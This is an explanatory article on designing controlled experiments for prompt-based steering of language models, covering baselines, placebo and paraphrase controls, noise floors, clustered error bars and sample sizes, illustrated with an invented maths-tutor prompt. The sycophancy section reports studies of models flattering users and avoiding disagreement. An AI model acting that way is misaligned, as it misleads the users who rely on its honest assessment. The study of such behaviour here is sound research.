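# Baselines and controls for testing prompt-based steering of language models

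## What does it mean to steer a model with a prompt, and which claims need a test?

Prompt-based steering means changing how a language model behaves by adding text to its input. A language model is a program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. As the model runs, it computes intermediate values called activations. Some steering methods edit the weights or activations directly. In prompt-based steering, the developer instead puts instructions before the user's text, which changes the output without directly editing either.

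*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) expresses this in symbols. If a model M gives the output M(x) for an input x, then steering it with a prompt p gives M(p‖x), where ‖ means that x follows p. The effect of p is the difference between M(p‖x) and M(x). Measuring it requires both outputs, and most mistakes in this area come from trying to infer it from M(p‖x) alone.

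### How instructions reach the model

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, distinguishes system messages (from OpenAI), developer messages (from whoever builds an application on the model), user messages (from the person typing) and assistant messages (from the model itself). When instructions conflict, system messages take priority over developer messages, which take priority over user messages. Researchers mostly use "system prompt" for any standing instructions at the start of a conversation, whoever wrote them. Users usually do not see this text.

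Users may also not know that a system prompt is there. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Anthropic, Claude's developer, starts every conversation in its own apps with a system prompt, but that text does not apply to the API that outside developers use. "Claude without a prompt" therefore means different things in the app and in a developer's software, which matters when measuring unprompted behaviour.

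Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text the model can refer to while generating a reply, including the reply itself. The system prompt, every earlier message and any attached document take up room in it. The input for each turn normally contains the whole conversation so far, so by the fortieth reply the system prompt comes before 39 completed exchanges. Anthropic's newer models have windows of 1 million tokens and its other models 200,000, but conversations can still outgrow them. When that happens in ChatGPT, OpenAI cuts the history, favoring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know. Anyone testing a prompt over a long conversation should check that the prompt was still in the window at the end.

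Replies also vary by chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up. One different word early on changes what follows, so sending the same prompt twice can produce quite different replies. The noise floor is how much the replies vary when a researcher runs the same prompt repeatedly.

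A persona is a character or role that the model plays, such as a simulated patient or a customer-service agent with a name and a manner. Models also have a default persona, the helpful assistant that training produces. Developers normally describe the persona in the system prompt, and some add mid-conversation reminders that restate the instructions. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried a crude version of this, reinserting the entire system prompt before each user message with a set probability. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a built-in method, in which the developer appends a system message at the point where a new instruction should start to apply.

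### Why long instructions and long conversations raise the stakes

System prompts in commercial products can be long. Anthropic's illustration of a session with its coding tool includes a 4,200-token system prompt that loads first and that the user never sees. Those tokens take up space in the context window at every turn, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect it calls context rot. A developer who could get the same behaviour from a prompt a tenth as long would have good reason to use it.

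Pydantic, a company that makes tools for building software on language models, tells developers that long runs suffer from "instruction fade" and presents mid-run reminders as the fix. That may well be right, but how much instructions fade and whether reminders help are both empirical questions. A developer who adds reminders without running a comparison won't be able to answer either of them.

### Three claims, each about a difference

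In an invented example, a company builds a mathematics tutor for fourteen-year-olds on a commercial model. The 2,000-token role prompt specifies a name, a patient manner, a rule against giving the final answer before the student has tried, and a long list of ways to offer hints. The company says that this prompt makes the model teach by hints and keeps it in role through a session of forty exchanges. Later, an engineer cuts the prompt to 200 tokens, and the company says that the short version works just as well.

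Each of these statements concerns a difference between arms, an arm being one condition of an experiment, such as "no added prompt" or "full prompt". Let S stand for an arm's average score for fidelity, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches what the prompt specifies. The claim that the prompt changes behaviour is then a claim about

S(full prompt) − S(no prompt).

A claim about drift has a time dimension. Drift is a systematic change in behaviour over a conversation, away from what the developer instructed or the model first showed. Li and colleagues measured it in two models of their day, LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, and found a marked loss of adherence to the system prompt within eight rounds. To say that some added text prevents drift is to say that scores fall less with it than without it:

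[S(late) − S(early)] with the text − [S(late) − S(early)] without it.

A prompt can raise every score in a session without changing how fast the scores fall, in which case it has changed behaviour but not reduced drift. When testing a reminder, researchers should keep the original system prompt in the comparison arm and remove only the reminder, as *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) does in its control arm.

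There may also be no drift to prevent. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' activations over 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of topic. The models stayed close to their default persona in coding and writing sessions, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional troubles or discussing AI self-awareness. If activations are a fair guide to behaviour, a developer who tests an anti-drift prompt on coding sessions will see little drift whatever the prompt contains.

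The claim that a short prompt does the work of a long one needs three arms, whether the engineer has trimmed sentences or turned them into symbols. The usual summary is the retained effect, the share of the full prompt's improvement over no prompt that the short one keeps:

retained effect = [S(short) − S(no prompt)] / [S(full) − S(no prompt)].

Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100 with the full prompt and 75 with the short one. If it scores 40 with no prompt, the short prompt keeps 88% of the full prompt's effect. If it scores 74 with no prompt, the short prompt keeps 17%, and the two scores are close only because neither prompt has much effect.

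### What else could explain a good transcript

Suppose the tutoring company supports its claims with a transcript of one forty-exchange session under the full prompt, in which the tutor is always patient and never gives away an answer. The transcript shows that the behaviour is possible, but it comes from a single run of one experimental arm, and at least six other explanations fit it.

| Rival explanation | Control | Comparison that removes it |
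|---|---|---|
| The model behaves that way anyway | No-intervention baseline | Full prompt against the same task and context without it |
| Any request would do | Plain-prompt control | Full prompt against one or two ordinary sentences asking for the behaviour |
| Any added text would do | Placebo prompt | Full prompt against text of the same length, position and form that lacks the relevant content |
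| Any rewording would move the score as much | Paraphrase control | Difference between arms against the difference that a rewording with the same meaning produces |
| Chance | Repeated runs | Difference between arms against the noise floor |
| The score rewards something else | Check on the measure | Scores against cases where the right answer is already known |

The no-intervention baseline comes first because a prompt's effect can't be measured without it. Xu and colleagues used a judge model, a language model that rates another model's outputs, to score how well replies expressed a target on a scale from 0 to 4. With a simple prompt, the model Gemma-2-9B scored 2.87 on broad sentiment targets, such as showing enthusiasm, and 2.57 on narrow ones, such as using the word "hooray". The prompt had a larger effect on the narrow targets, despite the lower prompted score. Without it, the model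 scored 1.40 on the broad targets and 0.00 on the narrow ones, so the prompt added 1.47 points on the broad targets and 2.57 on the narrow ones. The two cases also differ in headroom, the distance between the unprompted score and the best possible one. A prompt could add at most 2.60 points on the broad targets, compared with 4.00 on the narrow ones.

A plain-prompt control tests whether the tutor holds back answers only because one line of the role prompt tells it to. If so, the name, the manner and the list of hints contribute nothing to that behavior, and the company could have written only that line.

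Placebo prompts are a less obvious control, but they are useful because even irrelevant text can change a model's performance. In one experiment in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model did worse when it saw several candidate solutions to a problem before answering than when it solved the problem afresh. Replacing the candidates with solutions to unrelated problems, at similar length, reproduced much of the loss. Studies that add worked examples to a prompt have a similar problem, because the examples make the prompt longer as well as more informative. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) therefore recommends a control with random text of matched length.

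Rewording is a separate problem, because changing a prompt's meaning also changes its words. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Rewording a single sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender. They liken the paraphrase to a placebo, which suits their question, but the two serve different purposes in a steering experiment. The effect of the tutor's role prompt should survive a paraphrase, which keeps the prompt's content, but disappear with a placebo, which removes it.

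Repeating the test is enough to control for chance. Li and colleagues note that no single conversation can give a statistically significant result, and they averaged over 200 conversations. When the claim is that a short prompt matches a long one, chance can instead hide a real difference. With only a handful of noisy runs, almost any two prompts will show no significant difference. The company therefore has to show that the difference is small, which takes more runs than failing to find one.

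The measure can mislead even when the experiment has every arm it needs. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of short options and checked each choice with the order reversed. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered in the proper format but changed its choice 78% of the time when the order was reversed. A researcher who used only one order would have mistaken what was mostly a habit of choosing by position for preferences. For the tutor, a score that counts questions put to the student would favour a model that asks many pointless ones.

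### The arms of the tutoring experiment

The company's three claims together call for seven arms.

| Arm | What the tutor model receives | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| No-intervention baseline | The student's messages only | Behaviour without the role prompt |
| Plain-prompt control | "You are a maths tutor. Give hints and let the student try before you give the answer." | What the rest of the 2,000 tokens adds |
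| Placebo prompt | 2,000 tokens of rules in the same layout, about cataloguing museum specimens | Effect of length, position and form |
| Paraphrase control | The role prompt, reworded rule by rule | Sensitivity to wording |
| Full prompt | The original 2,000 tokens | The reference for all other arms |
| Shortened prompt | The 200-token version | Retained effect |
| Full prompt with reminders | The original, plus two sentences restating the role every ten exchanges | Whether reminders slow any drift |

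Everything else should stay the same across the arms, including the model version, temperature, mathematics problems and simulated student. Each arm needs many sessions, with scores from early and late in each session. Scorers should not know which arm a session came from.

A modest claim needs fewer experimental arms than a strong one. If the company claims only that its tutor gives away fewer answers with the prompt than without it, it needs just the baseline, enough repeated runs and a sound measure. If it claims that the careful writing of the role prompt is responsible, it also needs the plain request, the placebo and the paraphrase. Running such controls together is feasible. A single study by Babu and colleagues included a no-prompt arm, a generic assistant prompt, 529 words about ocean currents, other unrelated prose at matched lengths, a paraphrase and repeat runs.

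## What does the model do without the prompt, and how much does it vary by chance?

The no-intervention baseline gives S(no prompt), and repeated runs of it give the noise floor. Neither is hard to obtain, but a prompt can be removed in more than one way, and what the comparison measures depends on which way is used.

### Three baselines and the questions they answer

The tutoring company could delete its role prompt and send the model only the student's messages. It could compare its tutor with the provider's own app, where the model runs under the provider's default instructions. Or, if the tutor has been running for a year on an older prompt, the company could compare the new prompt with that one.

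| Baseline | What the model receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Empty system prompt | The task and nothing else | What does the prompt do to the model itself? |
| Provider's default prompt | The task, plus whatever instructions the provider's app or tool adds | Does the prompt improve on the product as people get it? |
| Prompt already in use | The task, plus the current instructions | Is it worth switching? |

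Beating one baseline doesn't show that a prompt would beat the others. For example, a new prompt can beat the old one because the old one made the model perform worse than it does with no prompt.

Many software projects now include a file called AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how to work on the project. A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They gave four models real programming tasks, including 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. They compared three conditions, in which the agent had the developers' file, a file it had generated itself, or no file.

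The developers' files beat the generated ones for all four models. In the February 2026 version of the paper, average success rose by about 4% with the developers' files and fell by 0.5% to 2% with generated ones, compared with no file. A later version describes both changes as marginal and neither as statistically significant. A team that compared only the two kinds of file would miss how small these changes were and conclude that writing the file by hand is worthwhile. Generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% or more.

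Gloaguen and colleagues removed the file but mostly kept each agent's default settings, so their no-file arm is a default baseline rather than an empty one. This baseline suits a developer deciding whether to write a file. A researcher who wants to know how the bare model behaves would also have to remove the agent's built-in instructions, which is often impossible in a finished product.

### Keeping everything else the same

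A proper baseline uses the same model version, settings and tasks as the prompted arm, and is run on the same dates. Providers update their models and the software that runs them, so a baseline score from last spring may come from a different system. It is safer to alternate between the two arms over the same days, using a dated model version where the provider offers one.

The machine used to run a test can also affect the results. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) repeated each task three times in each arm. The first set of repeats with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on a local computer, and the other two ran on a remote server. Success rates were nearly the same when Khatri excluded the first set. The change of machine could not have favoured one arm, because every arm had the same split between machines.

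*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do not accept a temperature of 0. The testers run those models without specifying a temperature and mark the scores with an asterisk. Anyone who copies a "temperature 0" baseline from a results table could therefore be comparing scores from different temperature settings.

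The model in the baseline arm must also have no access to the prompt. Coding agents explore the project folder, so an agent in the baseline arm could open AGENTS.md and read the instructions. Khatri deleted the file in every arm and supplied its text another way in the arms meant to have it.

### What the baseline can reveal

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied how models recover when researchers push their activations towards an unrelated topic. For example, a model explaining probability might start writing about body positions, then break off and begin again. Without the push, there was nothing to recover from, and no restarts occurred in 7,892 trials. With the push, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of responses. This rose to 31.7% when they added a sentence telling it to stop and get back on track if it noticed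 itself going off topic.

The sentence therefore accounts for about 24 percentage points, rather than the full 31.7 a reader would credit it with if there were no 7.4% baseline. If nobody had interfered with the activations, it would have had nothing to correct on these questions.

A score can also be so high or so low that no prompt could change it. In Khatri's follow-up on context files, two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, attempted 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its attempts with no file and 55.6% with the whole file in its prompt. Codex solved 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. On most tasks, an agent either succeeded every time or failed every time, with or without the file. Only a handful of tasks could therefore have shown an effect, even though the averages were near 55%.

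The remedy is to run the baseline first and select the tasks that the model solves only some of the time. Khatri did this with Codex and found four. On these, Codex succeeded 58% of the time without the file and 42% with it. This is some evidence against a hidden benefit, but four tasks with three attempts each are too few to establish harm. Tasks selected for one model may not suit another. Of the 15 tasks that both agents tried, six were borderline for one agent but not the other.

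Running the model without the prompt can reveal costs that aren't apparent from a transcript. The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments generally obeyed their files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file left it out. Agents with files also ran more tests and read more of the project. This extra work would have looked diligent in a transcript, and only the comparison with no file showed that it cost money and brought no clear gain in solved tasks. The file works for a developer who wants agents to use uv, but the results don't support the claim that it helps them solve more tasks.

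Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, reviewed 21 papers that used persona prompts to improve performance and criticised several for not testing the model without a persona. Without that baseline, if a model does better as a "graduate" than as an "uneducated person", we can't tell whether the first persona helped or the second made it worse.

They ran that comparison on nine models and 27 tasks with checkable answers, 21,575 questions in all. Depending on the model and the kind of expert persona, performance improved or did not change significantly on 78% to 100% of tasks, and got worse on the rest. Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of the tasks when the prompt described it as an expert in a very narrow field, and better on half as many. Personas tailored to each question significantly improved performance on average, but a fixed persona such as "an expert in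 biology" did not.

Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst cases. These figures use the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task, which will look bad partly by chance. However, a regression that pooled the tasks and models also found that irrelevant personas significantly lowered performance. All nine models date from 2024, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

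Results on open-ended questions are also mixed. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 questions covering 38 expert roles and found small overall differences. Personas did best on advice in areas such as medicine and psychology, while the plain baseline was often better for explaining concepts. A developer who tested only medical advice could easily have concluded that expert personas help in general. A judge model scored the answers, so these results are weaker evidence than results on questions with a known answer.

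### How much replies vary when nothing changes

A baseline average is of little use unless we know how much it varies by chance. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeatedly sent the same prompts to two small models, GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API and Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine, with no instructions meant to stabilise the replies. The prompts fell into five categories: loosely worded requests for summaries, loosely worded requests for advice, light constraints such as a three-line haiku, requests for a particular style, and strict constraints such as an exact number of sentences. One set of 100 prompts had 30 runs per prompt and another set of 25 had 20 runs per prompt, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

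Nicholson also tried two variations on exact repetition. In one, he made small changes to the prompt's wording that kept its meaning. In the other, he included each reply in the next input. The table gives the number of different replies divided by the number of runs, followed by the average word overlap between pairs of replies. Word overlap is measured as Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two replies share divided by the number that appear in either.

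| Temperature | Input | GPT-4o mini: different texts / overlap | Llama 3.1 8B: different texts / overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact repeat | 0.24 / 0.89 | 0.09 / 0.97 |
| 0 | Reworded | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.27 / 0.79 |
| 0 | Previous answer fed back | 0.20 / 0.97 | 0.10 / 0.91 |
| 0.7 | Exact repeat | 0.99 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.47 |
| 0.7 | Reworded | 1.00 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.40 |
| 0.7 | Previous answer fed back | 1.00 / 0.71 | 0.97 / 0.63 |

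Nicholson calls this variation between repeated runs "baseline behavioural drift", but "noise" is a better word because the variation has no direction and does not build up over a conversation. At temperature 0.7, almost every repeat produced a new text. Even at temperature 0, where the software is supposed to pick the most probable token every time, GPT-4o mini did not always produce the same text.

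The score of 0.24 means that 30 runs produced about seven different texts. A perfectly consistent model would score 1/30, or 0.03, not 0. The score can be far from the chance that a second request brings a different text, although Nicholson treats it as roughly that chance. If 30 runs split evenly between two texts, the score is 0.07, but a second request would bring a different text about half the time.

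Another limitation is that the study measures only wording, so two replies with the same meaning count as different. The study also reports that the random seeds for the Llama model were fixed across runs. That should have made exact repeats nearly identical even at temperature 0.7, yet 99% of the texts differed. The figures are good evidence that the noise floor is above zero, but they don't reliably show how high it would be for another model or measure.

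Outputs can vary at temperature 0 because computers round numbers as they add them, so changing the order of the additions can change the last digits of the total. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that providers process requests from several users together in batches, which can alter that order from one moment to the next. When two tokens are almost equally probable, these tiny changes can affect which one the model picks. Citing earlier experiments, the paper reports that accuracy on the same test can move by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0.

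*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several kinds of chip and batch sizes. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly varied, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. A prompt that makes two replies about equally likely will therefore tend to have a higher noise floor than one that makes a single reply nearly certain. Because the noise floor can differ between arms, researchers should repeat the prompted arm as well as the baseline.

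Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise, unless temperature 0 is what the researcher wants to study. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly across the questions from one third to certainty. At temperature 1 its average score is 67%. At temperature 0 it always gives the answer it favours, so it is always right on questions where its chance was above half and always wrong on the rest. The average rises to 75%, and the variance between questions grows to about five times what it was. The lower temperature has changed the model's behaviour, and repeating the questions cannot remove the added variance. The tutoring company should test at the temperature its students will get.

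The noise floor for a claim about a prompt is the chance variation in the score, not in the wording. A tutor may word thirty hints differently and never give away an answer, while two replies that differ by a single number may be a hint and a solution. The company should repeat its baseline sessions, score them as it will score the prompted ones, and see how much the average score varies between repeats.

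### Error bars

Suppose the tutor gives away the answer in 10 of 50 baseline sessions, a failure rate of 20%. Another 50 sessions would probably give a slightly different figure. For a proportion p from n independent sessions, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p) / n],

which is 5.7 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 9% to 31%. A prompted arm with 7 failures in 50, or 14%, is well within the range that chance could produce.

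This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that with fewer than a few hundred observations the intervals are usually much too narrow, and recommend other methods for small tests. For example, if the tutor has no failures in 20 sessions, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if it were certain that the tutor never fails. But a tutor that fails 14% of the time would still get through 20 sessions without a failure in about one of every twenty such tests.

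The error has two random sources. The model may answer the same question differently next time, and another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Asking each question several times and averaging reduces only the variation between answers to the same question. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

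Using the same questions in both arms reduces the noise from question difficulty. A hard question lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels when the researcher takes the difference question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how much this helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half of them, comparing overall scores from one attempt per problem can detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Pairing the results by problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared different models. Two prompts on one model will usually be more alike, so pairing should help more there.

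### Ten answers to one question are not ten observations

Researchers overestimate how much evidence they have when they count repeated attempts as independent. If the tutor gives away the answer to one problem because that problem is confusing, it will probably do so on the next attempt too, so ten attempts at that problem give less information than one attempt at each of ten problems. The forty exchanges in a session aren't independent either, because they share a student and a history.

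Statisticians call such groups clusters, and measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of responses in each cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike responses in the same cluster are. Responses are effectively independent when ρ is 0, and when ρ is 1 every response in a cluster is the same, so those after the first add no information. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative.

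Correcting for clusters of related questions can make the standard error much larger. Miller calculated the correction for Anthropic models on tests that ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. It made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one test, 1.9 times on another and 3 times on a third.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether researchers can predict the loss before running the full experiment. One benchmark generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. Versions from the same template had a ρ of about 0.74. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to another. With ten versions from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the right score only 51% of the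 time. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a ρ of about 0.04.

Correlations from a small pilot predicted the extra variation well when Qiu also accounted for the limited pool of templates. With very few clusters, a researcher cannot estimate the correlation from the main data and has to take it from a pilot or from earlier results. In tests built on a single software project, for example, intervals from resampling whole projects never contained the right score, because there was only one project to resample.

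### How many responses does a fair test need?

Suppose the tutor gives away the answer in 20% of its baseline responses and the company hopes the prompt lowers this to 15%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of independent responses needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85] / 0.05² ≈ 900.

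The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the bracket contains the variances of the two arms. The difference between the arms is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of responses needed.

Now suppose the company has fewer problems and asks each one ten times. With a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and each arm needs about 3,300 responses from about 330 problems. The company therefore needs fewer problems but has to pay for more responses. It can avoid much of this increase by giving both arms the same problems. The last two rows below use Miller's sample-size formula for paired tests, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two arms' problem-by-problem failure rates.

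| Design | Problems per arm | Responses per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems in each arm, one response each | about 900 | about 900 |
| Different problems in each arm, ten responses each | about 330 | about 3,300 |
| Same problems in both arms, one response each | about 690 | about 690 |
| Same problems in both arms, ten responses each | about 120 | about 1,200 |

Ignoring the clusters leads to false positives. If each arm had its own 90 problems with ten responses to each, the company would have 900 responses per arm, but they would carry only as much information as about 240 independent ones. Treating all 900 as independent would produce a significant difference about 31% of the time even if the prompt had no effect.

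Most published tests of prompts are far smaller than this. Khatri simulated a design with 17 tasks and three attempts at each, and found that it would miss a difference as large as 30 percentage points 43% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 120 to 200 tasks. In the simulation, going from three attempts to ten raised the power to detect a 15-point difference from 13% to 58%. That is still short of the usual 80%, but it is a large gain, which does not fit Khatri's conclusion that extra attempts barely help. Gloaguen and colleagues' test is better, with 138 tasks and one attempt at each, but it could also miss an effect of a few points. Together, the two studies make a large benefit from context files unlikely for the kinds of file and task they tried, but neither shows that the files make no difference.

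### Testing many things at once

A 5% error rate applies to a single comparison. If the company scores its tutor on twelve behaviours and the prompt affects none of them, the chance that at least one comparison looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, assuming the tests are independent. A report that mentions only the significant result would wrongly convince readers that the prompt works. The same problem arises if the company tries twelve versions of a prompt and publishes only the best result.

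The Holm correction is a common way to adjust for running many tests. With twelve tests, the researcher multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11 and so on, and stops at the first result that no longer falls below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the prompt had no effect. Khatri made twelve comparisons of running costs for Claude Code. One, on how much text the agent stored for reuse, had a p-value of 0.001, which became 0.012 after correction and remained significant. Khatri attributes this difference to the way the text reached the agent.

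One project's file warned that its full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Khatri also found that Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it. The warning may explain the difference, but Khatri found the pattern by looking through the data and labels it exploratory. Confirming it would require a new experiment with that comparison chosen beforehand.

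Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran so many comparisons that some would have come out significant by chance. With 27 tasks and a 5% significance level, one or two false positives per model and persona type would be normal. Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse with a narrow-expert persona on about six tasks. That is more than chance would readily produce, but we can't tell from the count which of the six effects are real.

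For the tutor, the simplest protection is to choose one main measure and one baseline before the first run. The measure could be the share of sessions in which the tutor gives away the answer. The company can still examine patience, tone and the number of hints, but it should test anything it finds there on new sessions before claiming it.

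## Does an elaborate prompt do better than a plain request?

When a long role prompt beats no prompt, the result may show only that asking for the behaviour works. The difference between the two arms is a sum of two effects:

S(full) − S(no prompt) = [S(plain) − S(no prompt)] + [S(full) − S(plain)].

The gain from an elaborate prompt consists of what a plain request of one or two sentences achieves and what the rest of the prompt adds. Suppose a tutoring model holds back the answer in 60% of sessions with no prompt and in 90% with a 2,000-token role prompt. If a single-sentence request gets it to 88%, the request accounts for 28 of the 30 points and the remaining text for two. If the request gets it only to 65%, the remaining text accounts for 25. Comparing the full prompt only with no prompt would show the same 30-point gain in both cases.

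Plain requests often work well, as Xu and colleagues' simple prompt did on narrow sentiment targets. The better a plain request works, the less room an elaborate method has to improve on it.

### What makes a plain-prompt control fair

The plain request should appear in the same places as the elaborate prompt, and as often. If the role prompt sits in the system prompt and two reminders follow later, the plain request should also go in the system prompt and be repeated at the same two points. Otherwise the test compares one instruction with three. If the elaborate method also lets the model reason before it answers, shows it examples or makes a second call to a model, the plain arm should include these too, or another arm should test them without the method's special wording.

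A single plain request is a poor sample of the ones someone might write. "Give hints, not answers" and "Let the student try first" may work differently, and a researcher who tries only one of them can't tell whether a poor result is due to plain requests in general or to that wording. Testing five or so wordings is enough to show how much the results vary. Their average result estimates what an ordinary developer would get. Comparing the elaborate method with the best wording, chosen fairly, shows whether the method achieves anything that some work on a single sentence would not.

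If an engineer revised the role prompt twenty times after looking at results, they should also try twenty versions of the plain request, so that both get equal tuning. An elaborate prompt is also much longer than a plain request, so it might do better because of its length alone, which the placebo prompt tests.

### How choosing the best prompt inflates its score

Suppose the engineer's twenty drafts are equally good and no better than the plain sentence. With any of them, the tutor holds back the answer on 70% of problems in the long run. The engineer tests each draft on a different set of 100 problems and keeps the highest-scoring draft. Chance moves each score by about 4.6 percentage points (the standard error for a 70% rate on 100 problems), so some drafts will score above 70% and some below. The table shows the winner's average score.

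| Drafts tested on 100 problems each | Average score of the best draft | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 75% | 70% |
| 20 | 78% | 70% |
| 100 | 81% | 70% |

The plain sentence had one attempt and averages 70%, so the company would typically report an eight-point advantage that does not exist. Using the same 100 problems for every draft reduces the inflation, because an easy set raises all the scores together, but the replies still vary by chance. A larger test also reduces it, and with 1,000 problems per draft, the best of twenty would average a little under 73%.

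The remedy is to pick the best draft and the best plain wording on one set of problems, then run those two once on a separate set. In the example, both would average 70% on the second set. That set gives a fair test only if nobody revises the drafts after seeing its results. When many problems come from one template, as in Qiu's benchmark, all the problems from a template should go into the same set.

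### Turning statements into questions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should be critical. It is a good test case because the plain request is obvious, namely to ask the model not to be sycophantic. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared that request with the less obvious method of having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it.

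They first looked at what triggers sycophancy. They took 40 yes-or-no questions without a clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and wrote each in 11 versions. One was the question itself. The other ten made a claim, and varied in how certain the user sounded (a bare statement, "I believe" or "I am convinced"), whose view it was ("I believe" or "the user believes"), and whether the claim was positive or negative. This design is factorial because the versions combine the factors systematically, and nested because certainty and perspective vary only within the claims, since a question has neither.

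GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times, in 150 to 200 words. Two judge models, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, scored each of the 13,200 replies from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a maximum of 15. Scores were close to zero when the user asked a question, higher when the user made a claim, and highest when the user sounded certain of the claim and spoke in the first person.

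In the second experiment, every arm used a system prompt based on the same three steps: take the user's input, begin by repeating it in quotation marks, then respond to what was repeated. The plain arm added "without being sycophantic" to the third step. In the one-step arm, the second step told the model to repeat the input as a question. In the two-step arm, one model rewrote the input as a question, and a second model received only that question.

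The study reports a coefficient for each arm from an ordered logistic regression, which models the odds that a reply scores above any given level. The last column below converts each arm's difference from the no-mitigation arm into a change in those odds.

| Arm | Coefficient | Change in the odds of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 1.13 | – |
| Plain request | 0.51 | −46% |
| One-step rewriting | 0.16 | −62% |
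| Two-step rewriting | −0.55 | −81% |

The plain request therefore has almost two thirds of the one-step method's effect on the regression's scale (0.62 out of 0.97). One-step rewriting still does better, with odds about 30% lower than with the plain request. The two-step method beats the plain request by much more, but that comparison is less equal because the method needs an extra model call and the answering model never sees that the user holds an opinion.

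Dubois and colleagues also had models change "I believe" to "the user believes" before answering. This lowered the sycophancy coefficient from 1.42 with no mitigation to 1.19, a small but statistically clear gain. The plain request, which used only three extra words, lowered it to 0.73, a reduction three times as large. Without the plain request for comparison, the change of perspective would have looked like a modest success.

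The plain arm controls well for position and form, because only a few words differ between the arms. But Dubois and colleagues used a single wording, which named the behaviour, and a sentence that described it ("point out weaknesses in the user's view") might have done better. The analysis also pools the three models, although GPT-4o was far more sycophantic than the other two, so the margin may differ between models.

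The intervals around the coefficients are also too narrow. The second experiment used 176 prompts, which suggests 16 questions in 11 versions each, but the regression has no term for the question. It also treats ten replies to one prompt, and two judges' scores of one reply, as independent observations. Because the arms used the same questions, their ranking is more reliable than the reported precision of the gaps between them.

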